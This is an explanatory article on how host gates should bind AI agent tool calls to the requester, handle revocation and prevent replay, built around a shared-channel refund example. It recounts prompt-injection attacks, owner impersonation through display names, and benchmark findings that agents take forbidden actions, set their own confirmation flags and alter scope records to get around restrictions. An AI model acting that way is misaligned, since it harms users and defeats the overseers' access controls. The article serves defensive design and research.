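# Requester Binding, Revocation and Credential Freshness for Gated AI Agent Tool Calls

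## What does a host gate check before a tool call runs?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can take actions such as looking up a record, sending a message or moving money. The model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and supplies values for its arguments. The host is the application that runs the model, receives its proposed tool calls and executes them. Many hosts also have a gate, a component outside the model that allows or refuses each proposed call before it runs.

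Most of the ideas behind such gates come from access control, the part of computer security that deals with who may do what, and are decades older than agents. In a conventional application, a logged-in user presses a button and the server checks that user's rights. With an agent, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, planning steps, retrieved documents, earlier tool outputs and other agents may all come between a request and the resulting call. When the call reaches the gate, it may be unclear who requested it, whether the permission behind it is still valid, and whether someone has already used that permission.

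For example, the tools of a team assistant in a workplace chat might include one for looking up orders and one for issuing refunds. Dana, the finance lead, may approve refunds of up to $1,000, while Sam, a trainee, may only look up orders. Both write to the assistant in the same channel, and the host holds a single company credential for the payment service.

### From proposal to effect

Dana writes that order 4127 arrived broken and asks for a $400 refund. The host has already given the model a list of tools. Many hosts get that list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tool servers. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), defines separate messages for discovering tools and using them. The host's client sends "tools/list" to get the name, description and argument format of each tool a server offers,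 and "tools/call" to have the server run one of them.

After reading Dana's message, the model emits a block that names the refund tool and gives the order number and the amount. Das (2026) compares the forms this block takes in *tool_use Is Not invoke()*, an individual proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard. Anthropic's models produce a "tool_use" block with an identifier, a name and an input object, while OpenAI's produce a "tool_calls" list in which the arguments are a string of JSON, a common text format for data. In the ordinary loop Das describes, the host takes each block, finds the function with the matching name, runs it with the values the model supplied, and appends the result to the conversation for the model to read.

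The payment service receives nothing, and no money moves, until the host runs the function, even if Dana can already read the block in the transcript. A gate acts after the host parses the block and before the host runs the function. If the gate refuses the call, the host returns an error under the block's identifier so the model can explain the refusal or try something else.

Models stream their output, so Das would have the gate judge only finished blocks. A model may also propose several calls in one message, and each needs its own decision, since permission to run a search should not also permit a payout. For MCP, Das puts the gate in the client, where a single gate covers every server the agent can reach.

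The server can also hold up a call when a tool needs a confirmation or a missing value from the user partway through. In the July 2026 revision, which Model Context Protocol (2026) announced, the server responds with a request for input, and the client resends the call with the user's reply. A person can therefore intervene at the host before it sends the call, or through the server before the call completes.

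### The reference monitor

The gate descends from the reference monitor, which Anderson (1972) proposed for the US Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. In successful attacks on the systems of the day, a program, or the operating system working on its behalf, reached data that the program's user had no right to see. The reference monitor is meant to prevent this by checking every attempt to reach a program, a file or a device against what the user may access. It must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test.

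All three requirements apply to gates for agents. The gate must be tamper-proof, so no text the model reads or writes can change its rules. It must run on every access, so the agent can't have a side route, such as a general command-line tool that reaches the payment service directly. It must also be small enough to test exhaustively, which is a reason not to use a second large language model as the gate. The source of the gate's information matters too. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can label its own tool as read-only or destructive, but the protocol requires clients to distrust these labels unless they trust the server.

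Complete mediation is the security rule that a system must check every access when it happens, not only once at startup or login. Agent builders can easily miss two consequences of this rule. The system must reliably identify the source of each request, and a cached decision becomes wrong as soon as the underlying authority changes.

Anderson correctly based the check on "the access authority of the user on whose behalf the program is executing". On a shared computer in 1972, that user was normally whoever had logged in and started the program. The chat assistant is one long-running process that serves the whole team, so its login identifies the assistant but doesn't show whether Dana or Sam asked for the refund.

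### Three checks and their vocabulary

A gate can check three things about the refund call, and products often supply one of them under a name that suggests all three.

Tool exposure determines which tools the model can call. If the host never connects the refund tool, nobody can get a refund through the assistant. A check on argument values determines whether the amount, order and destination are acceptable, and a check on the requester determines whether whoever is behind this call may do this now. The requester is the principal on whose behalf the call is made. A principal is any party that can hold authority, whether a person, an organisation, a service or an agent. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) also describes the principal as the unit of accountability. If the log attributes every refund to "the assistant", the finance team cannot tell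 who was responsible for any of them.

Limiting which tools the model sees can do part of the requester check. Model Context Protocol lets a server vary its tool list according to the authorisation sent with the request, so a host that presented Sam's own credentials could receive a list without refunds. This works in a private session, but in a shared channel the model reads Dana's and Sam's messages together and has one tool list for both. If the host uses a single company credential, the server cannot distinguish between them. The list can also be out of date. The specification's sample reply has a lifetime of 300,000 milliseconds, so a host that relies on a cached copy with that lifetime may keep offering a tool for up to five minutes after the server has removed it.

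The check on the requester must cover both who they are (authentication) and what they may do (authorisation). Surapani and colleagues stress that an agent with a valid credential may still lack authority for a particular request. That authority starts with a grant, which is a recorded decision to give a permission, made by someone entitled to give it. The company's decision that Dana may approve refunds up to $1,000 is a grant.

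A grant is often made portable as a capability, which is a token or handle that lets whoever holds it perform a stated operation on a stated resource. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that the system accepts as proof of authorisation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also uses "capabilities" for the optional features that a server declares, and some security writers use "capability gating" to mean tool exposure. An identifier that points at a resource is not necessarily a capability. For example, MCP servers often give the model an identifier for a shopping basket or a database transaction to pass back in later calls. Under MCP guidance, a server that authenticates its callers should treat this identifier only as a name and check the caller's authorisation each time it appears.

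On a server without authentication, the same identifier is a bearer credential because it works for anyone who has it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), which specifies how to use bearer tokens on the web, defines them as tokens that any party in possession can use without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. Bearer credentials are convenient, but anyone who obtains a copy can use it.

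Revocation means withdrawing a permission before it would otherwise end, as when Dana moves to another department and the company takes away her refund rights that afternoon. A credential or approval is fresh if it reflects the present state and is not an old one that someone is reusing. Replay means reusing an old credential, message or approval to obtain a further effect, such as a second refund from one approval. A common defence is to make credentials expire soon. Microsoft's protocol documentation page *Replay Attack* states that a suitable validity period limits how long a token remains open to replay. Expiry does not prevent replay within that period.

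### What agent frameworks check by default

Most teams build their host on a framework, so the framework's defaults decide which checks most agents have. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits the public source code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit examines whether each framework checks the concrete argument values against a policy after the model emits a call, and refuses the call before it runs if the check fails.

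By default, LangChain, LlamaIndex and the Stripe toolkit control which tools are exposed to the model, but none checks whether the argument values are appropriate. LangChain looks up the tool by name, in common cases validates the form of the arguments, and runs it. Developers can attach callbacks, but a callback's return value does not reliably stop the call, and the human-review middleware is optional. LlamaIndex confirms that the tool exists, then passes on the model's arguments. The Stripe toolkit permits a fixed list of actions and relies on a Stripe key with restricted scope. Within those limits, it forwards the model's values for amount, currency, customer and payment. An account number can pass schema validation even if the money should not go to that account.

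In Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration on a simulated merchant system, a fixed model output contained a call to redirect payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain's default path executed it. This is a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone induces a program with broad authority to misuse that authority. ScopeGate, the gate the paper proposes, blocked the same call. It refuses any tool that its policy does not list, any restricted argument outside its permitted values and any amount over a ceiling. If the policy requires it, a call must also include a key that lets the receiving service recognise duplicates. ScopeGate also refuses a call if an error occurs.

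The finding that the defaults lack a check has stronger evidence than ScopeGate does, because it refers to exact versions of public code that anyone can read. It covers only the public repositories, not Stripe's remote server, and a developer may add the missing check. ScopeGate stopped all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised attempts made over 40 rounds by a model that was given the reasons for each refusal. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls. However, one researcher designed both the gate and the tests, and the prepared attacks had exposed a hole in an earlier version, which let an amount of "not a number" past the ceiling.

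Mellafe Zuvic defines per-call authorisation to include the principal and the session, but ScopeGate's published decision procedure never reads the requester's identity. Its rules apply to tools, so a $1,000 ceiling on the refund tool would stop a $4,000 refund and allow a $400 one for anyone, including Sam. ScopeGate also requires the policy to stay fixed for the whole conversation. That prevents an attacker from changing the rules partway through, but it would also prevent an update if Dana lost her refund rights after the conversation began.

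### Whether anyone asks a human

A confirmation prompt may not cover these gaps, even though a person who sees the refund can judge its amount and circumstances. Under Model Context Protocol, there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a tool call, which in standards language is a recommendation that implementers may set aside for good reason. The protocol also leaves open whether the host or the server asks.

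Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry and examined tools that can delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They estimate that 90% of these tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82–95%). Most of the rest accept a flag such as "confirm=true", which the model can set itself.

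Servers that ask the user a question depend on the host to relay it. The researchers found 168 destructive tools that ask by default. When the host cannot relay the question, 30 proceed anyway, 100 fall back to a flag the model can set, and 38 refuse.

Of 41 popular open-source host products, 32 have no approval step by default, including 16 of the 25 finished applications and all 16 development kits. Yao and colleagues then paired the sampled tools with the applications and found that in 60.7% of pairs, a destructive call would run with no enforced human approval. Including seven closed-source applications, which they judged from documentation, lowers the figure to 47.5%. Both figures are shares of software pairs under default settings, not of users or calls. AI models did most of the tool classification, though two human annotators agreed with them on the form of confirmation for 58 of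 60 tools.

The team also tested an attack on four development kits. A user asked the agent to delete one note, and the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete another. Four of five low-cost models carried out the planted deletion in 479 of 960 runs; the fifth never did. The confirmation flag often failed to prevent the planted deletion. When the planted text did not mention the flag, models that attempted the deletion set it themselves and succeeded in 127 of 169 attempts.

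If every host prompted by default for each tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, the unapproved share would fall to 5.4%. Including destructive tools that the researchers' automatic search had missed raises that estimate to at least 10.6% across all hosts. But users would also see prompts in 82.6% of the application pairs where the tool had looked dangerous but was not, up from 32.5%, and people who see that many prompts may stop reading them.

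Even when someone reads the prompt and clicks "approve", the click does not show that they had authority over refunds, or that the refund that later runs is the one they saw on the screen. In a shared channel, the person who clicks could be Sam. Yao and colleagues count whether a blocking human decision exists, which is the right measure for their purpose but does not cover these two checks.

### How agents behave when the gate checks only names

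In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model given clear instructions can keep to its limits unaided. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, has 286 tasks developed from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions outside the authorisation. In one, the user lets the agent diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but not post there. The test environment deliberately leaves the forbidden action possible, along with a way to finish the task without it. An agent behind a gate that checks only tool names is in much the same position.

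Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, which covered four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent frameworks. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best configuration to 26.6% for the worst. It was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%). It was also similar among runs that completed the task, 19.1% of which included a forbidden action.

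In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than under malicious instructions planted in their material (23.5% against 17.6%), so a gate that only looks for attacks would miss much of the overstepping. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often (14.0% of runs against 21.6%). This is a correlation, and agents that ask may be more careful in other ways.

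The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues shows that capable models regularly take a forbidden action when it is within reach, even when a proper route is available, so something outside the model has to refuse it. The results don't support their broader conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. The tasks come from cases where agents had already gone wrong, and many were designed to put pressure on the agent, so the rate in everyday use could be quite different. An AI model also judged the runs, though a human who labelled 100 of them agreed with it on 97.

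### Calls that look the same

What that outside component needs to know becomes clear from five versions of Dana's refund.

| What happened | Call that reaches the gate | Right answer | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana asks for a $400 refund | Refund order 4127, $400 | Allow | She holds a grant that covers it |
| Dana asks for a $4,000 refund | Refund order 4127, $4,000 | Refuse | The amount |
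| Sam asks for a $400 refund | Refund order 4127, $400 | Refuse | The requester |
| Dana asks for $400 after losing her refund rights | Refund order 4127, $400 | Refuse | The present state of her grant |
| The host resends Dana's $400 refund after a timeout, though the first one went through | Refund order 4127, $400 | Refuse | Earlier use of the same approval |

A gate that checks only tool names allows all five calls. A limit on the amount blocks the $4,000 refund, but the other four calls have identical names and arguments, so a gate that checks only those and allows Dana's legitimate refund will also allow Sam's. To distinguish these calls, the gate needs facts from outside the call, which the host must supply from a source the model cannot write to.

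## Why does the gate need to know who asked?

Sam, the trainee, tells the assistant that a customer is unhappy and asks for a $500 refund. A gate that checks only tools and amounts allows the call, and the payment service, which receives only the company's credential, pays. Sam had no other way to make this payment, because the company had deliberately withheld the authority that the assistant supplied.

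This is the confused deputy problem again, this time with a colleague in place of an attacker.

### Hardy's compiler

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, named the problem after an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler collected statistics about how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its own system directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in the directory, which also held the company's billing records.

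Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. When the compiler tried to open that file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for the directory. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers several checks that the compiler might have made and rejects them all. It could not refuse every file in the system directory, because some users had a legitimate reason to write there. A list of sensitive files would need a new entry whenever someone added one. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone else added the licence. Similarly, if a team connects a payment credential to an assistant that previously only looked up orders, any message that people could already send it could now trigger a refund.

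Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, with no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare first added a system call for choosing between the two. Some applications soon needed more than two, and permissions for things other than files needed separate mechanisms. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, where the user passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and the compiler holds a separate capability for its statistics. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for that file to pass to the compiler.

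### The formal version

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the problem for agents. They write R for the set of permissions, each a pair of a party and something it may access. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target for an authenticated user and

(user, target) ∉ R, while (agent, target) ∈ R.

In words, the user isn't allowed to access the target, but the agent is, and it does so. Their example is an employee who asks an assistant to show everyone's salary. In Sam's case, (Sam, refunds) is not in R, but (assistant, refunds) is. If the gate can identify Sam as the requester, it can test the first condition and refuse. Without the requester's identity, it can test only the second, which is true of every refund the assistant could issue.

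Logging Sam in does not solve this, since Sam is a real employee with a valid account. Siu and colleagues classify the attack as a failure of "source authorisation", but their formal condition for that property requires only that the instruction come from an authenticated source, so Sam would pass. The refund would violate their separate condition on information flow, which requires a permission linking the source of a call's arguments to their destination. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk had earlier defined what it means for a conventional program to be free from such attacks.

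The framework also assumes a function that identifies which input led the agent to act. The researchers present it as an ideal that real systems can only approximate. In a shared channel, that function would have to determine whether the refund call came from Dana's message or Sam's.

### Asking the model to keep track

The model reads the whole channel, so a team might instruct it to accept refund requests only from Dana. How well this works depends partly on how the model identifies the speaker. Chat interfaces divide a conversation into a few roles, typically system, user and assistant. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, found that the interfaces they tested had no separate roles for different people, so everyone's messages go into one "user" role, with names added as ordinary text. Sam can also type Dana's name, which may look much like the host's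 own label unless the host removes or escapes it.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, their benchmark for assistants with several users. In its access-control test, the model guards confidential information, such as a salary database, and has a list of who may see it. Over up to ten rounds, it answers both authorised and unauthorised people, and some of the unauthorised people falsely claim to be authorised, apply pressure or use role-play. The privacy score measures how well the model withholds the information from unauthorised people, and the utility score measures how well it serves authorised ones.

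| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GLM-5.3 comes closest to both protecting the data and serving the people entitled to it. The two GPT models in the table protect the data largely by refusing those people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 serves nearly all of them but has the lowest privacy score of the 26 models. Scores also worsen during a conversation. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

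Even GPT-5.2's perfect score depended on other speakers being present. When it was alone with the same attacker, it leaked protected information in 32% of episodes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, protected the data better when alone with the attacker.

Adding better information to the prompt did not reliably help. In a related test with conflicting user instructions, the team added to the prompt an authenticated register of each person's identity and authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B and fell by 5.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no clear change for the other two models.

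The scenarios are synthetic and another model plays the users, so these scores do not predict leak rates in a real company. The test is easier than a real channel in one respect, because its speaker labels are always correct. A few lines of ordinary code could therefore get every case right by looking up each speaker in the list.

### A changed display name

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports what one agent did when a requester used a false name. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to chat channels, stored memory and tools. The agent in the eighth case, Ash, ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and had an owner called Chris.

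A researcher who was not the owner asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name on Discord, the chat service, to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord gives every account an identifier that stays the same when the display name changes. Ash noticed the mismatch and refused again.

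The researcher, still using the name Chris, opened a new private channel where Ash could not see the earlier exchange. This time Ash accepted the researcher as its owner, mainly because of the display name and the tone of the messages. It began preparing a system shutdown. On the researcher's instructions, it also deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and interaction records, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access.

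This was one attack on one agent, so it can't establish a failure rate. The agents had unrestricted command-line access, and no gate stood between the model and its tools. The two outcomes are still worth comparing because the researcher's permanent identifier was the same in both channels. The model used it in only one, whereas code that compared it with Chris's identifier would have rejected the researcher's request both times. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's identifier into the agent's instructions as a partial fix. Ash would then have that identifier in every channel, but the model would still make the comparison.

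Making the model more cautious does not solve the problem. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), which covers four hosted assistants, starts from the observation that an assistant can correctly say it cannot verify the claim "I am your developer". The assistant must still decide how to treat the person who made the claim, and nothing in the conversation can settle that.

### Checking a name that the model supplies

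The model can also state whom or what a call is for in one of the call's arguments, which the server then checks. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a service that keeps separate the data of many client organisations, known as tenants. A manager who runs several hotels might be entitled to the records of all of them but be working on only one. The model names a tenant in its call, and the server confirms that the manager is entitled to that tenant's records.

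In 41 trials, the researchers gave the model a plausible pretext for reading another tenant's data. The model tried to read it in 26 trials, and the server supplied the data every time, even though its check worked correctly. The check establishes only that the manager was entitled to request those records, not that the manager did so. One successful manipulation therefore exposes everything the user is entitled to, not just the hotel they had open. A "requested by" argument on the refund tool would fail similarly, because the gate would check the rights of whomever the model named.

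After the team removed the tenant argument, no tool call could request another tenant's data. But agents had permission to write to the stored record of which tenants were in scope, and in 12 of 56 trials they altered that record to get around the restriction. The record of who is asking therefore also needs protection, and Baig and colleagues take it from a signed credential. Their design assumes one authenticated user per session, so it would not distinguish Dana from Sam in a shared channel.

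Giving the model capabilities, as Hardy gave them to the compiler, would not be enough either. The compiler's programmers knew which instruction wrote the statistics and which wrote the debugging output, so they could attach the right capability to each. A language model has no equivalent place to attach one. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model draws no inherent distinction between instructions and data and only predicts the next piece of text, and it calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies. A model with access to both Dana's and Sam's capabilities could use Dana's to carry out Sam's request, so the host has to decide whose authority goes with each call.

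### When the host identifies the wrong person

This mistake can occur in ordinary code too. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), a January entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described a flaw in ServiceNow's AI platform, which companies use to automate IT and office work. The flaw let someone who had not logged in impersonate a user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. It scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. In October 2025, ServiceNow had fixed the systems it hosts.

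AppOmni, the security company that found the flaw, said an attacker needed only an employee's email address (Knowles, 2026, *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*). The attacker could then trigger actions by AI agents under that employee's identity, including an administrator's. When TechRadar published *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, there was no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

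In Hardy's case the program had more authority than its user. At ServiceNow, an agent could stay within the named user's rights and still act for an impostor. A gate that looked up those rights would have approved the action, because the system had already made the error of accepting an email address as proof of identity. Colleagues and customers know people's email addresses, and mailing lists include them.

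OpenClaw's security advisories from 2026 show smaller versions of the same error. OpenClaw lets an operator list the people who may give it commands. According to OSV's *GHSA-2ch6-x3g4-7759* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, affected versions also compared that list with the conversation's identifier. If the operator had listed a group chat, anyone in the group could count as an authorised sender. GitLab's *GHSA-c28g-vh7m-fm7v* (2026) describes a case in which the operator had used a wildcard to let anyone send messages on a channel and had not named an owner for commands. OpenClaw then applied the wildcard to owner-only commands, so anyone allowed to message the assistant could also configure it.

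Another advisory, OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026), closely resembles the attack on Ash, except that the mistake was in the access-control code. OpenClaw could match its list of permitted Slack users against display names, which people can change. The advisory recommended listing permanent Slack identifiers instead until operators installed the fix. In GitLab's *GHSA-w5ww-7chg-mxcq* (2026), OpenClaw could give certain interactive responses on Telegram the status of an authorised sender before checking its list of permitted senders.

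These advisories describe flaws that the project has fixed, not known attacks, and each flaw depended on particular settings. The wildcard flaw did not by itself give access to the tools reserved for the owner. The flaws show that a group chat, a wildcard or a display name is unsafe as proof of who made a request, because a group chat includes many people, a wildcard matches everyone, and a display name matches anyone who chooses it.

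### The case of a single user

Many people run an assistant only for themselves and may reasonably ask why it needs requester binding, a verifiable link between each call and whoever asked for it. The formal definition of a confused deputy attack partly supports their doubt, because it requires a target that the agent can access and the user cannot. If the agent can do only what its user may do, no such target exists, and an attack in this sense is impossible.

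OpenClaw is built on roughly this assumption. Its *Security trust model* supports one installation for a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them, and people who do not trust each other need separate installations. Controlling who can log in is enough for someone who is the only person able to message the assistant, connects only their own accounts and gives it nothing written by outsiders.

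It works less well for a team. Dana and Sam may trust each other completely and still have different rights over refunds, so the test should be whether everyone has the same authority. According to OpenClaw's documentation, separate chat sessions help with privacy but do not give each user separate permissions on a shared agent.

The single-user argument also fails once the assistant reads text from elsewhere. According to OpenClaw's guidance, planted instructions can reach an assistant through web pages, emails or attachments even when only the owner can message it. Suppose Dana asks her private assistant to summarise her inbox, and one email contains an instruction to issue a refund. Dana is logged in and may issue refunds, so a gate that checks only whose session it is will allow the call. Siu and colleagues class this as indirect prompt injection, not as a confused deputy attack, because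 the instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and does not serve the user's task. To stop it, the gate must check whether Dana asked for this refund as well as whose assistant is making the call.

David C recommends a strict rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes that party's text. Customers cannot issue refunds, so an assistant processing a customer's email could not issue them either. The rule would block the planted instruction, but it would also prevent Dana from having the assistant read a complaint and refund the customer if the complaint is justified.

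Siu and colleagues are more permissive and let outside text influence an action that serves the user's task. One of their examples shows how hard this rule is to apply. A user asks an agent to order the ingredients for a recipe, and text on the recipe page specifies which payment card to use. The user requested the purchase, but the choice of card came from the website, so one tool call combines decisions from two parties.

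Outsiders can also influence an agent through other agents. By default, an OpenClaw agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can read and message the sessions of every other agent on the same installation, so a message to Dana's assistant may come from an agent that someone else has influenced. In another of the *Agents of Chaos* cases, Ash sent a second agent a link to a set of rules that an outsider could edit. Authority can also widen as agents pass work along a chain. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, an agent with permission only to summarise invoices reads a planted payment request and hands it to a finance agent without the read-only limit. The payment tool receives a valid credential and cannot detect that the user never asked for a payment.

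A scheduled job may make a tool call when nobody is in the conversation. OpenClaw agents can create jobs that continue after the chat has ended. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could also wake every 30 minutes to follow a checklist that they could edit. Anyone who persuaded such an agent to add a line could influence every later run, including runs when only the owner was using the assistant. The gate needs a record, made when the job is created, of who asked for it, because otherwise it can check only the assistant's own authority.

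## How can the gate tie a tool call to the person who asked for it?

When a refund call reaches the gate, the requester's name can come from the model, the host, a login session, or a signature that Dana's device puts on each message. The source determines what an attacker must control to impersonate Dana.

| Source of the requester's name | What an attacker must control |
|---|---|
| The model writes it into the call | Any text that the model reads |
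| The host attaches it to the call | The host, or whatever the host uses to recognise people |
| A login session carries it | The session's credential, or a way to write into the session |
| The user's device signs each message | The user's key, or the device that holds it |

An attacker who takes over the gate itself defeats all four designs.

### Names from the model, the host and the session

The model can name the wrong requester even when nobody is attacking. In *μ-Bench*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested voice assistants that serve several people in one room. The simulated speakers had their own goals and permissions, and the tools trusted whichever speaker the assistant named as the requester. The researchers ran four commercial assistants on the benchmark's 408 cases involving tools. Depending on the assistant, 21.8% to 71.8% of conversations included at least one call that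 used the wrong person's identity or went beyond what the speaker wanted or was allowed to do.

In one restaurant conversation, Cameron, who had no permission to use any tool, asked how many people a booking was for. Gemini 3.8 Live looked up the booking, attributed the call to Avery, who did have permission, and gave Cameron the answer. Such calls are easy to miss because the task still succeeds. GPT-Realtime-2 completed 65.4% of the cases, but only 52.5% without an unauthorised or misattributed call.

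The host can identify the account that sent each message, so it can attach the requester's name without input from the model. Model Context Protocol messages have a metadata field for this, separate from the arguments that the model fills in. In the prototype from *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), the host reserves part of that field, and both ends of the connection reject anything the model puts there. The gateway takes the principal, the session and the audience (the service for which a credential was issued) from outside the model's arguments. This prevents the model from setting the name, but the host can still attach the wrong one, as OpenClaw could when it matched Slack users by display name.

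With a login session, the host relies on a separate service to identify people. In the hotel system that Baig and colleagues built, that service issues a signed token listing the hotels a user may access. The server reads permissions only from the token, and a proxy in front of it removes any identity the caller adds to the request. The code that reads the token can still contain mistakes. During development, the team found that it treated a hotel number written in Arabic-Indic digits as the same number in ordinary digits, so two groups that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same hotel.

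A single login for the whole channel still doesn't separate Dana from Sam.

### A signature on every message

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, proposes a gateway that verifies the author of each message. The gateway runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, and each user receives a secret key at enrolment. A refund request from Dana goes through these steps:

1. Dana's software collects five fields: her user identifier, the session identifier, a hash of the message (a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes), a random value for one-time use, known as a nonce, and the current time. It signs all five with her key and sends the signature with the message.
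2. The gateway checks the time and refuses the message if it falls outside a window, which is 300 seconds by default.
3. The gateway computes the signature again from its own copy of Dana's key and refuses the message if the two differ.
4. The gateway records the nonce and refuses any later message that has the same one. Someone who captures Dana's message can't send it again, even within the 300 seconds.
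5. The first verified message in a session ties that session to its author. If the author is Dana, the gateway rejects messages from anyone else in the session.
6. Each verified message becomes the session's active message for a limited time. When the model proposes a tool call, the host must repeat that message's identifier. The gateway looks up the user and then checks the user's role, the argument values and how often the user's workspace has called the tool.

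If Sam writes "This is Dana, refund order 4127", Sam's device signs the message with Sam's key. The gateway applies Sam's permissions regardless of who Sam claims to be.

The signature is an HMAC, a code that only someone with the secret key can compute. Because the gateway holds a copy of every key, it could forge a signature. The company can accept the gateway's log as evidence that Dana sent a message, but an outsider who distrusts the company has no reason to. Dana also needs software that can sign her messages. If the team's chat application can't do this, a connector has to sign for her, and the gate again depends on the host to identify her.

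More importantly, the signature covers Dana's message, not the tool call. The repeated identifier shows that Dana recently wrote something in this session, but she may not have asked for this refund. A refund call prompted by a planted email in her inbox would still carry the identifier of her genuine message.

### The evidence for aiAuthZ

Kodathala first measured how often models refuse dangerous requests unaided, testing fifteen models on eight scenarios adapted from the incidents that Shapira and colleagues recorded. Each model ran each scenario five times at different randomness settings, and a dangerous call in any of the five runs counted as an attempt. Fable 5 refused all eight scenarios, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused only three. Qwen3 Max completed only four scenarios and attempted the dangerous call in three of them.

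With the gateway in place, no dangerous call went through for any model, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. Kodathala acknowledges that the absence of dangerous calls follows directly from the set-up, in which the policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner and the test treated every caller as someone else. The test does show that protection no longer depends on the choice of model, but not how hard it would be to obtain the owner's identity.

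A comparison on nine of the incidents gives better evidence for checking the requester. The full design blocked all nine, while a version with only argument rules blocked four. A version without argument rules that used delegation tokens, which record authority passed from one party to another, blocked none. In the five incidents that the argument rules missed, someone posed as another person and used a tool that is normally permitted, so whether to block the call depended on who was asking. Kodathala wrote the two reduced versions to imitate competing systems, so the comparison measures the value of each component, not the performance of those systems.

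The third test used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark of planted instructions, with two models and 20 pairs of task and attack in each condition. The gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and password changes. Neither model completed an attack even without the gateway. The gateway also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient because the policy allowed only known payees. This reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% for both models.

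In the banking result, the list of known payees did all the blocking. Requester identity played no part, because the planted instructions ran under the user's own identity. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) reports the same gap in a different external monitor. The monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, but in another test, an intermediary with a valid token got files within that token's scope deleted in 31 of 42 trials. The monitor confirmed that the intermediary had access to the files, but could not check whether anyone with the right to decide wanted them deleted.

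The gateway also has no effect on tools that bypass it. Kodathala left the built-in command-line, file and web tools switched on in two agent runtimes, and the models used them for the sensitive action without going through the gateway. One remedy is a program that checks the configuration for overlapping tools, and another is a network whose only exit is the gateway. Kodathala considers keeping secrets only on the gateway the strongest remedy. If the company's payment credential is stored only there, a tool that bypasses the gateway cannot make a payment.

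### Dana and Sam in one thread

In aiAuthZ, a session belongs to one user. If Dana writes first, the gateway rejects Sam's messages in that session, so a host that serves a shared channel needs a separate session for each user. The host then has both users' session and message identifiers, and if a single model reads the whole channel, the host could attach Dana's identifiers to a call that Sam's message prompted. The gateway would accept the call because the identifiers are genuine and match each other.

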